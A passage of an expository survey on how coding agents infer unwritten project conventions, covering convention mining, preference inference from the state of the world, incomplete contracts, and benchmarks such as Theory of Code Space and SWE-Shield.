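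A project partway through a migration is a harder case because the majority pattern is out of date. Suppose the shop's maintainers decide that handlers should report errors in a new way, and they convert one of twenty. The old way now has 19 examples and one exception, which gives a z-score of about 0.75, and the tool lists the converted handler as the probable mistake. NATURALIZE's resistance to bad examples doesn't help. In a test where randomly chosen variables were given meaningless names, it suggested such names less often than they occurred, but those bad examples were scattered, while the old pattern in a migration is consistent.

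Engler and colleagues found a case of this in a commercial system. A function named `GetFrame` could once fail, so its callers checked for failure. Developers then changed it so that it couldn't fail but left the checks in place, and people writing new code copied them.

Agents are unpredictable when a codebase is partway through a migration. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents chose an option 21% of the time when it appeared in one of the three task handlers, and 49% of the time when it appeared in two. So even after developers had converted most of the relevant files, an agent would have been about as likely to extend the old pattern as the new one. Version history could help, as it does in ArchLint, because the old pattern disappears file by file and doesn't come back. A written rule also works. When all six handlers used the unwanted option, agents chose the other one in 59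 of 60 trials if a rule said it took priority, but in only 38 if they had a code example without the rule.

Pasted code inflates a z-score just as it inflated the count of handlers in the web shop. A hundred paths that all follow a rule give a score of 3.3, but if developers pasted them from four originals, the score should be about 0.7. Mistakes get pasted too. Engler and colleagues found the same faulty null check in twenty places and the same use of freed memory in seven. The null checker could report all twenty copies because each one contained the same contradiction. A checker that relies on counting can miss a pasted mistake, because enough copies make it the normal pattern.

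Agents add to the copying. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of requests on the same project and reports that they read 83.6% of the relevant existing code for the first request but only 35.4% for the fifth. They also reused less of their own earlier code, even though they had nearly always read it, and left duplicates behind.

Coding agents also copy mistakes they can recognise. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions. In the first, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, for example because it checked that data fitted into the space set aside for it, while in the second, the similar code was less secure. The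 share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the second version, and it fell for every agent, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

When asked to review their insecure code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. An explanation given afterwards may not be the real cause, but here the comparison between the two versions supports it. Telling agents to follow the existing style made the problem worse, and telling them to be careful about security reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The usual instruction to respect a project's conventions therefore does harm when the agent can't tell a convention from a repeated mistake.

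Some exceptions to a rule are legitimate, and counting alone can't identify them. In Linux, some functions exist only to take a lock for other code, which releases it later. They look just like faulty functions that forget to release a lock. Engler and colleagues therefore added a second ranking inside each function. If a function releases the lock on most of its paths but not on one, the omission is probably a mistake. If it never releases the lock, it is probably one of these helpers, so its warning moves down the list. This works because the helpers follow a recognisable pattern. It wouldn't work for the shop's nightly stock report, because the report's direct queries look just like the spending page's.

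Rules about where code belongs are the hardest for these methods. NATURALIZE covers only names and formatting, and a similar model would probably not flag the spending page's direct database query, because the `data` folder is full of similar ones. The query is wrong only because of the folder it is in, and a model that uses only the previous four tokens has no information about folders. A template such as "a handler that needs shop data calls `data`" could capture this rule, if somebody thought of writing it.

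No template of this kind would help with the rule that only `data` may calculate what an order cost. A tool would first have to recognise that two differently written calculations produce the same business figure. And if developers have followed the rule, the project contains only one example of the calculation, so there is no majority to learn from.

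## Reading preferences from an arranged world: the robot and the vase

Several of the web shop's pages display what an order cost. The developers who wrote them could have added up the prices in a line or two, and none did. Counting examples can't show that only the `data` folder may calculate this figure, but the lack of other calculations is evidence for that rule, because developers who didn't care where the calculation belonged would probably have written a second one by now.

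Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of inference into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the door, it has no reason to walk around the vase. But Alice has been moving about the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can infer much less from the carpets, since they would look the same whether or not she liked walking on them.

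### From the state of the room to a reward

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), tries to infer Alice's reward function, which scores how good each state of the room is. A state s has features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and each feature has a weight. The reward is the weighted sum θ · f(s), where θ is the vector of weights. A negative weight on broken vases means Alice wants to avoid them.

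1. Assume that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived.
2. Pick some weights θ and work out how she would have behaved if they were hers. The algorithm assumes that she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good.
3. Consider every sequence of actions that could have produced the room as the robot finds it, and add up their probabilities.
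4. Change the weights so that this total rises, and repeat until it stops rising.

The total in step 3 is the likelihood of the observed state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) × ∏ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

- s₀ is the state the robot finds, and s₋T is the state T steps earlier.
- p(s₋T) is the probability that Alice started in that earlier state.
- sₜ and aₜ are the state and Alice's action at step t.
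- πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that she takes that action if her weights are θ.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the action leads to the next state.
- ∏ multiplies these two probabilities over all steps from −T to −1.
- Σ adds the results for every possible past that ends in s₀.

Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, she has a 20% chance of breaking the vase if she doesn't care about it and a 1% chance if she does. The vase survives ten crossings with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if she doesn't care, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if she does. An intact vase is then about 8 times as likely if she cares, and after twenty crossings about 71 times as likely. But if the vase stands in a corner that she never passes, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

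The inferred reward mostly favours leaving the room as it is, so the robot also needs its instruction. RLSP adds the two: θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where θ_spec holds the weights given in the instruction and λ sets how much they count.

### Five small test worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods in five simulated worlds, each a small grid of squares. The first method only follows the instruction. The second also penalises any change to the features of the initial state. The third, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states unreachable, as breaking a vase does.

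| Method | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, full instruction | Batteries, partial instruction | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Penalty for any change | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | partly | no | yes |
| RLSP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the toy-train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalised for any change broke the train immediately, because the train's movement counted as change and a broken train stays still. In the apple world, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some trees. Only the robot using RLSP inferred that Alice wanted it to pick more.

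The battery world shows that RLSP can produce the right behavior even when some of the preferences it infers are wrong. Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running. RLSP inferred that she wanted a working train and also that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. The robot then delivered the remaining battery to the train.

RLSP failed in the last world because the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot couldn't tell from the unbroken vase whether she cared about it, so it walked through the vase. Oddly, the robot avoided the vase when it had less information. If it didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

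The assumed number of steps, T, also affected the results. When T was too small, the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted. When T was too large, it still inferred correctly what not to do, but it stopped picking apples because it inferred that someone who had collected only two in 100 steps didn't want them very much.

These experiments demonstrate RLSP more than they test how well it would work in a house. The researchers designed the worlds, including the one where it fails, to show its properties. They also gave RLSP the relevant features and the exact effects of every action.

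### A repository as an arranged room

A codebase is also a place that people arranged before the agent arrived. Treating it this way adds to counting examples because it takes into account what else the developers could have done. Going through `data` takes a little more work than querying the database directly, so twenty developers who each chose it are stronger evidence of a preference than twenty who took the only convenient route. If the web framework generates the call to `data`, the unbroken rule is weak evidence, like the far-away vase, because nobody came close to breaking either.

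A coding agent also has an advantage over the robot. RLSP has to simulate the past, while a repository's version history records much of it, including who made each change and often why. But the record is incomplete, because a developer who thinks of a shortcut and decides against it usually leaves no trace of that decision.

The comparison is weakest where it assumes a single, roughly rational actor. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), notes that in any realistic environment many people act at once and constrain each other. If one maintainer of the shop insists on `data`, and the other developers use it only because she reviews their patches, the code looks as if they all had a mild preference for it.

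Shah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way to use several people's behaviour. Each person has a different task, but they may all respect the same background conditions, such as not breaking vases. Comparing their behaviour could then separate what they share from what each was trying to do. This suits code rather well, because the shop's twenty handlers do different jobs and a convention would be among the things they have in common, along with anything the programmers all copied.

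Another problem is that people leave messes they don't want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. Plenty of code is messy for the same reason. Unfinished changes are also hard to interpret, because what they suggest depends on how long the developers are assumed to have had to finish them. If two of the shop's twenty handlers report errors in a new way, and the developers had five years to convert the rest, they probably gave up on the idea. If they started last week, the new way is probably the one to follow. The files are identical in both cases, but an agent can distinguish them by the dates in the version history.

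The follow-up also shows when the past is worth reconstructing. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns to simulate backwards from the observed state, so it can work in worlds with too many possible pasts to list. It was tested on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". When the goal was to run backwards and it was given a single snapshot, Deep RLSP scored 5,730, while a much simpler method designed only to keep the body looking like the snapshot scored 12,443. But only Deep RLSP came close to reproducing a cheetah balancing on one leg. In code, copying what is visible is probably enough for naming and layout, but less so for rules that make sense only to someone who knows how the code came about.

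### Careful developers or careless ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of people's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner" that turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help identify R, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

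The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment, and does it perfectly.
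- The person wants the exact opposite and fails completely, every time.

They also show that if a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the opposite and always acts against those wants. The descriptions of the two pairs differ only slightly in length.

The absurd pairs have counterparts in code. Suppose all twenty of the shop's handlers check twice that the customer is logged in, once at the start and once just before replying. Perhaps careful developers wanted the second check because a login can expire during a slow request. Or perhaps somebody left it in the first handler after debugging, and everyone else copied that handler. Both explanations fit all twenty files, and both predict that the team's next handler will have two checks.

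An agent that assumes the team has no particular preferences will treat every pattern as habit, while one that assumes the team meant every line will treat every pattern as a rule, including leftover debugging code. Both assumptions are shorter to write down than a realistic account, which has to separate the patterns the developers intended from those they merely copied.

This last step is the weaker part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, because human biases are intricate, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple theory of it. A complicated account can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour if it describes how the behaviour came about. The margin would be small, though, because one can build an absurd account by taking the sensible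 one's predictions and adding that the person wanted nothing.

The ambiguity often doesn't matter. If the agent only has to write the handler that the team would have written, it can include both checks without knowing why they are there. The ambiguity matters when the agent faces a new situation or needs to improve on the existing code. The agents that Sun and colleagues studied copied security flaws that they could recognise as flaws, as we would expect from agents that faithfully predict flawed code.

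### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they routinely judge each other's aims and errors and often agree. Language models have probably learned many of them from human writing.

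One such assumption is that developers don't keep doing extra work for no reason. It supports the intended reading of `data`, which takes each author some effort. It helps much less with interpreting the second login check, because pasting a handler with two checks is no more work than pasting a handler with one.

The assumption can also mislead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of people who smoke every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats their mistakes as random will infer that they want to smoke. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, where a reward seems larger when it is close. In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the routes suggested someone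 who had set out for the café and given in to doughnuts on the way.

Developers under deadlines behave similarly. Someone who writes a direct query on a Friday and means to move it into `data` on Monday may still support the rule. So a few such queries are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, particularly if a comment marks them as temporary.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed mathematically that very mild errors in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Researchers have tried adding known biases to this link by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, and learning the link from data.

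Evidence about how a decision was made can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and staying in the hand instead of folding. Either she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases, but she reached it by different steps. If an observer could read those steps, and the names in them meant what they appeared to mean, the observer could tell which she wanted.

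For the login check, the equivalent would be a commit message (the note attached to a recorded change) explaining that logins sometimes expire, or a review in which a maintainer asked for the missing second check. It would also help to find a case where a careful developer would write different code from one who was copying. If a developer wrote a very fast handler from scratch and left out the second check, with a comment that a login can't expire so quickly, that would suggest intention. Messages and reviews are also behaviour, so they establish intention only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they write there. That assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that every repeated pattern has a purpose.

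### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, approach the vase from economics and law. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. People almost never write one because they can't foresee everything, extra terms take effort to write, and some conditions are hard to describe or check. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't state that the peas mustn't be rotten. Rewards for machines are incomplete for similar reasons, so gaps in them are normal and mostly unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to rate every possible output for every possible input.

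Incomplete contracts work because shared norms fill the gaps. If somebody hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but it has implied terms, and the worker knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation by violating them. She also knows that these terms depend on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will mind if she breaks the vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a machine to be able to predict what a given community would judge to be wrong, rather than have a fixed list of norms built in.

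The request for the spending page is a contract of this kind. It leaves out `data`, perhaps because whoever wrote it doesn't know the rule or thinks it too obvious to mention. The authors stress that a norm is a pattern in a group and can't be reduced to individual preferences. So a coding agent needs to predict whether the project would reject a direct query, which is easier than working out what each past developer wanted.

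It also changes the problem of the login check. The second check is now a convention if reviewers send back every handler without it, even if it began as a leftover. The number of files that contain it doesn't make it a convention if nobody would notice its absence. The agent still needs evidence of what reviewers object to, and a codebase that contains only accepted work provides little of it.

The paper relies on analogy and reports no experiments, and the analogy fits some conventions better than others. Nearly everyone knows not to break a vase, but only four people may know a team's rule about one folder, and there is no court or body of law to consult about it. An agent with a general sense of good programming could infer that database queries should be kept together, but not that this team keeps them in `data` or exempts the nightly stock report.

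Models have trouble even with widely shared norms. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday requests in a simulated phone environment, where they could discover unstated requirements by looking around. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space doesn't extend to active projects or files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary requests.

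### Learning preferences from demonstrations

More recent studies let language models infer preferences without an explicit formula for how people behave. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. For each task, a model receives three demonstrations by a simulated person, then a vague instruction in a new room. The demonstrations contain several regularities, and the model has to work out which one applies.

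The results below are for GPT-5.5, which received the demonstrations as written logs. Planning error is the number of steps that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the model's plan into the correct one.

| | How to handle and store things | What order to do things in |
|---|---|---|
| Named the preference correctly, with demonstrations | 92.5% | 78.0% |
| Named it correctly, without demonstrations | 82.0% | 18.7% |
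| Planning error, straight from demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Planning error, stating the inferred preference first | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Planning error, when told the preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

Common sense was nearly enough to work out where things go, but almost useless for the order of tasks, which required observing the particular person. Project conventions probably divide similarly, with some that a model can infer from other projects and others that it can learn only from the project itself. Most of the planning error disappeared when the model was given the preference, at least for handling and storage, so inferring the preference was the harder part. Having the model write down the inferred preference before planning cut the error by more than half for handling and storage, and by somewhat less for order.

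Preferences that show only indirectly are harder to infer. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tested whether models could use a user's earlier requests to fill in a setting the user had left out. Someone who has picked a low price range, free entry and a certain type of car may want something cheap in a new category. The models did worst when they had to apply a preference to a setting they hadn't seen before. The agent building the spending page faces much the same task if no earlier page has added up a customer's orders.

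The problem is also harder in a repository than in these studies. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), which learns preferences as written rules through conversation, assumes that they stay stable while the system is in use, which isn't true of a team partway through a migration. Xu and colleagues give the model the relevant demonstrations, while a coding agent has to find the relevant files among thousands of others before it can infer anything from them.

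## Finding planted rules in generated codebases: Theory of Code Space

To score an agent on finding unwritten rules, a researcher has to know the rules, and nobody has a full list for a real project. Sapunov's 2026 benchmark, Theory of Code Space, solves this by using a program to generate small codebases and plant the rules in them. In *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov objects that existing benchmarks check only an agent's output, such as whether its patch passes the tests, and ignore the understanding of the architecture that the agent forms as it works. In Theory of Code Space, the agent explores and reports but changes no code, which isolates the first two of the five steps, finding the evidence and inferring the rule.

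Another advantage of generated code is that agents can't have seen it in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) shows why this matters, using SWE-bench Verified, a common set of repair tasks from real projects. Changing each project's presentation, but not what its code does, lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Agents then took extra actions, over 80% of which went into exploring the code and finding the right place in it.

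### A pipeline with hidden wiring

Each codebase is a Python program of 27 to 30 modules (files of code) that passes data through a series of stages. A configuration file lists the stages in order. A registry module reads this list and loads the stages, and a runner module passes each stage's output to the next. The stage files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, and the codebase has no separate documentation. It also includes a folder of old code that the pipeline doesn't use, as a distraction.

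The modules depend on each other in four ways.

| Dependency | Meaning | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Import | one module imports another | the import line |
| Call | one module calls another's functions | the call, usually next to an import |
| Registry wiring | the registry loads a stage | the configuration file |
| Data flow | one stage uses another's output | the configuration file, the runner and both stages |

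The last two kinds make up about a third of the dependencies, and an agent can't find them by following imports. If the configuration file lists `mod_c` right after `mod_b`, then `mod_c` relies on whatever `mod_b` produces, but neither module mentions the other.

Sapunov also planted 15 or 16 constraints in each codebase. Some forbid a dependency, some allow access to a module only through its interface, and some require a chain of checks on the data. One constraint forbids stages from importing each other. A test enforces it, so it leaves clearer evidence than the web shop's rule about `data`.

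The agent can take 20 actions, such as opening a file, searching the code or inspecting a function. After every three actions, it has to describe its current understanding of the architecture in a fixed format, listing the modules, dependencies and constraints it has found.

### How much of the architecture the agents found

The scores combine precision, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall, the share of existing items that the agent reported. If P is precision and R is recall, then:

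F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a codebase has 40 dependencies and an agent reports 25, of which 20 are correct. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. A perfect list has an F1 of 1. An agent can't score well by reporting only the few dependencies it is sure of or everything it can think of.

Sapunov tested six language models and, for comparison, simple programs that explore by a fixed rule. The table shows the three models that scored highest on constraints, and three of the simple programs.

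| Explorer | F1, dependencies | F1, constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.664 | 0.778 |
| Program that reads configuration files first | 0.577 | 0 |
| Program that opens files at random | 0.538 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.516 |
| Program that follows imports | 0.293 | 0 |

None of the other three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) beat the configuration-first program on dependencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always right about the dependencies it reported, but it reported only 13.8% of those that existed, which gives an F1 of about 0.24.

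The random program's score shows that finding files was fairly easy in this test. With 20 actions and at most 30 modules, even an explorer with no strategy sees most of the code. When Sapunov cut the budget to 10 actions, the random program's score dropped to 0.056, and the configuration-first program's to 0.175. The 10-action test is closer to work in a real repository, where an agent can open only a small part of the code.

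The models' advantage came from understanding the files they opened. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both found all the registry wiring. Data-flow dependencies were harder to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found half of them, GPT-5.3-Codex found 31%, and Claude found none. Claude had read the runner's code but hadn't opened enough of the stages that the runner connects.

### Constraints that agents reported only when told what to look for

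Every model scored zero on constraints at first. The scores in the table come from a second version of the instructions, which defined each type of constraint and gave worked examples. These scores also reflect relaxed matching, which doesn't require answers to match the expected form exactly.

Sapunov concludes that the models were already capable and the first instructions were at fault. That is probably partly right, because an agent can notice a rule and still fail to write it in a format nobody has explained. But the new instructions also changed what agents looked for. On one codebase, GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more stages after the more detailed request exposed gaps in its own map, and its dependency score rose from 0.392 to 0.636.

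The definitions resemble the templates that Engler and colleagues used on Linux, where a person supplied the form of the rule and the tool filled in the names. But nobody tells an agent building the spending page that the project might have rules about who may query the database, so the 0.778 probably overstates how many rules the same model would notice during ordinary work.

The wording of the instructions also affected the ranking. Claude led GPT-5.3-Codex on dependencies by 0.639 to 0.564 under the old instructions, but GPT-5.3-Codex led by 0.012 under the new ones. Each model explored each of three codebases only once, so the 0.012 lead is too small to show that GPT-5.3-Codex is better.

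### Choosing files and being shown them

An agent's map may be poor because the agent opened the wrong files or because it misunderstood the right ones. To separate these causes, Sapunov presented the same codebases to two models in four ways.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.3-Codex, dependencies | Gemini 2.5 Flash, dependencies | GPT-5.3-Codex, constraints | Gemini 2.5 Flash, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
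| Files it chose itself | 0.676 | 0.469 | 0.739 | 0.516 |
| The files GPT-5.3-Codex had chosen | 0.665 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.665 |
| Files picked by someone who knows the architecture | 0.737 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.349 |
| All files at once | 0.457 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.696 |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given every file, it did slightly better on dependencies than GPT-5.3-Codex did when exploring on its own. Much of Gemini's weak result in the first row therefore came from trouble choosing which files to open. GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse when it received all the files at once than when it explored, perhaps because nearly 30 files were too many to sort through together. Scores varied a lot between the three codebases, but GPT-5.3-Codex did better by exploring in all of them.

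On constraints, by contrast, both models scored highest when they saw all the files and lowest when they saw the expertly picked ones. A likely reason is that many constraints forbid something. Apart from the test, the only evidence that stages may not import each other is the absence of such imports, which means little until an agent has read most of the stages. A few well-chosen files can therefore show how a program fits together without revealing rules of this kind.

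### Losing parts of the map

Because the agents reported every three actions, Sapunov could see their maps change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's map reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions, but its next report left out 12 correct dependencies. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest of the models, never dropped a correct dependency.

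Sapunov suspects that some models lost items because they wrote a fresh summary at each request instead of updating the previous one. More generally, a model may represent more of the architecture than it writes down, and the scoring can penalise it for details of format. Of 40 wrong dependencies that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported, only two were invented. Nearly half named a real connection but gave it the wrong type, often because the code both imported and called the same thing and the instructions hadn't said which to report.

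Writing the map also affected the exploration. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 on dependencies when its earlier maps stayed in view, but 0.538 when it wrote only one map, at the end. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the maps in view barely changed the dependency score but raised the constraint score from 0.273 to 0.516. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that a model planned better after stating the preference it had inferred. The main scores describe agents that are regularly prompted to write down what they have found, which most coding agents are not.

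These results all come from one type of program, a Python pipeline, and from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Sapunov has published the tools and invited others to test more models.

Zhu and colleagues did test newer models, but they measured the code that agents wrote, which can differ from what an agent would report. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at finding planted constraints. In one test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the relevant handlers of an open-source Go project so that they all wrapped their replies in an outer layer. Sonnet then added a new handler in 30 runs and never used the wrapper, while GPT-6 Sol used it every time. In a TypeScript project, Sonnet used the wrapper in all 30 runs. Sonnet's score for describing constraints in a generated pipeline is thus a poor guide to whether it will follow a particular convention in a particular project.

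### Rules hidden in parameters and configuration values

Generated codebases also lack the special cases that pile up in a program over decades. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, studied a shopping mall management program that has many of them after more than 20 years of use. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, translate 12 of its features into C# from Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The agent had the old code for each feature and worked without human corrections. Before it started, the engineer who maintains the program had listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations in the old code, so the researchers had an answer key, as Sapunov did.

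The agent reproduced 70% of the listed items overall, with 92% for the simplest features and 47% for the two most complex. Of the 100 failures, 94 were items the agent left out and six were items it implemented badly. It had access to the code for all 100.

Alves and colleagues noticed that the agent usually carried over rules that the old code stated as explicit validations, but tended to miss rules in other forms. Two of the missed rules came from the feature that manages types of consumption, such as water and energy. In the first, an optional parameter, `NaoEnergia` (roughly "not energy" in Portuguese), removes energy from the list of types when switched on. The second prevents users from deleting certain consumption codes. Some of these codes depend on `cfg_codigotr`, a variable whose value the program loads from its database at startup, so the source code alone doesn't show which codes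 those are.

The first looks like a convenience for whoever calls the function and the second like a comparison with some setting, so neither looks like a business rule. But the agent didn't need to understand them, because it only had to copy the parameter and the comparison. An agent adding a new feature has a harder job, because it has to recognise that an old condition expresses a rule and work out whether the rule covers the new code.

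The location of a rule also mattered, sometimes more than its difficulty. In three features of medium complexity, most rules were grouped in the classes that represent business concepts, and the agent reproduced 92% to 95% of them. In a fourth, which manages mobile devices, many rules were scattered through the code for individual screen fields, and the agent reproduced only half. It also reproduced a smaller share of the rules in the simplest features (83%) than in the medium ones (85%), because some of the simple features' rules were in screen code too.

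The study covers one system, with one attempt per feature. It supports the contrast between explicit and hidden rules with examples, because the researchers didn't count how many rules of each kind the agent missed. The scoring seems sound. The maintainer did it by hand, and a second engineer who independently scored the business rules agreed on 149 of the 160.

They disagreed, for example, about a rule that no two mobile devices may have the same IMEI, the number that identifies a phone. The agent had found this rule and rewritten the check correctly, but as a separate function that the code for adding and updating devices never calls. The second engineer counted the rule as carried over, but the maintainer didn't, because the new program would still accept a duplicate.

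## Passing the tests and breaking the design: a Django patch and 296 reviewed patches

The maintainer of the shopping mall program could check the agent's work against a list of rules. Most projects have no such list, but many keep a record of what reviewers asked contributors to change. Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, has such a record for a bug that took about eleven years to fix.

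The bug affected forms in which a user picks one item from a list. Suppose an order form should offer only the warehouses that serve certain branches of a company. To find them, Django joined the table of warehouses to the table of branches, which gives one row for each matching pair. A warehouse that served two of the branches therefore appeared in the list twice. In one report on Django's bug tracker, choosing such a warehouse crashed the program, because a lookup that should have returned one warehouse returned two.

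Wesseling reported the bug and supplied a patch in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*. According to Django's *Ticket #11707*, the patch added one call, `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. A maintainer accepted the patch, then undid it shortly before a release, after urandom pointed out in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that some queries now failed. A database has to compare rows to find the repeated ones, and PostgreSQL can't compare values of its `point` type, which stores a position. Another developer found the same problem with long text fields in Oracle's database.

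Ten years later, a new pull request (a patch submitted for review) reopened the question. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewers compared `distinct()`, `Exists()` and `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes duplicates in Python after the database has returned them. They chose `Exists()`, which checks in the database whether each warehouse has at least one matching branch, so each warehouse appears once and the database doesn't have to compare whole rows.

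Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro. Its patch added `distinct()` and passed every test for the issue in the SWE-bench benchmark, so the issue counted as solved. Nobody submitted the patch to Django, but the maintainers would probably have rejected it, because they had already reverted the same change once.

The tests missed the problem because nobody had found a practical way to test for it. When a Django developer asked for a test that reproduced the old failure, Wesseling replied that such a test was hard to write. Three years later, another developer read the discussion and couldn't tell what the problem had been.

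The agent wouldn't have found a warning in the surrounding code either. Django used `distinct()` in other places, and its developers had only worked around the general problem, so an agent that counted examples would have found support for the call. By searching the function's version history, it could have found the commit message for the reversal, which mentions errors with some custom fields. But it couldn't have drawn a simple rule against `distinct()` from that message, since reviewers were willing to consider the call again ten years later.

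### Turning old reviews into constraints

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called SWE-Shield to measure how often this happens. It adds design constraints to existing repair tasks. These are project-specific limits on how a change may be made, beyond what the change must do. Each constraint describes a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, when each solution applies, and example code. For the Django bug, the problem might be that a join produces duplicate choices, and the acceptable solution might be to use `Exists()` when the code must work with several kinds of database.

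The researchers obtained these constraints from old code reviews in four steps, and a fifth applies them to new patches.

1. Extracting suggestions. A language model reads each review discussion six comments at a time and lists the design suggestions and the reasons given for them. It skips procedural requests, such as asking the contributor to update an outdated patch.
2. Confirming adoption. Review comments usually quote the lines they are about, so a program can check whether those lines changed between the first and final versions of the patch. If they did, a model judges whether the old code broke the suggestion and the new code follows it. Rejected suggestions stay on file as possible alternatives.
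3. Grouping. A program groups suggestions that seem to address the same problem, and a model merges each group into one constraint or splits it into several.
4. Linking constraints to issues. Some constraints come from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue. For others, a model describes the changes in the accepted patch, and a program looks for constraints with a similar meaning.
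5. Judging patches. Three language models each label a patch as satisfying a constraint, violating it, or neutral, meaning that the constraint doesn't apply. "Satisfied" and "violated" each need two votes. Otherwise the label is neutral.

The grouping step uses a similarity score:

s = 0.8 × (similarity of meaning) + 0.2 × (closeness in the review process)

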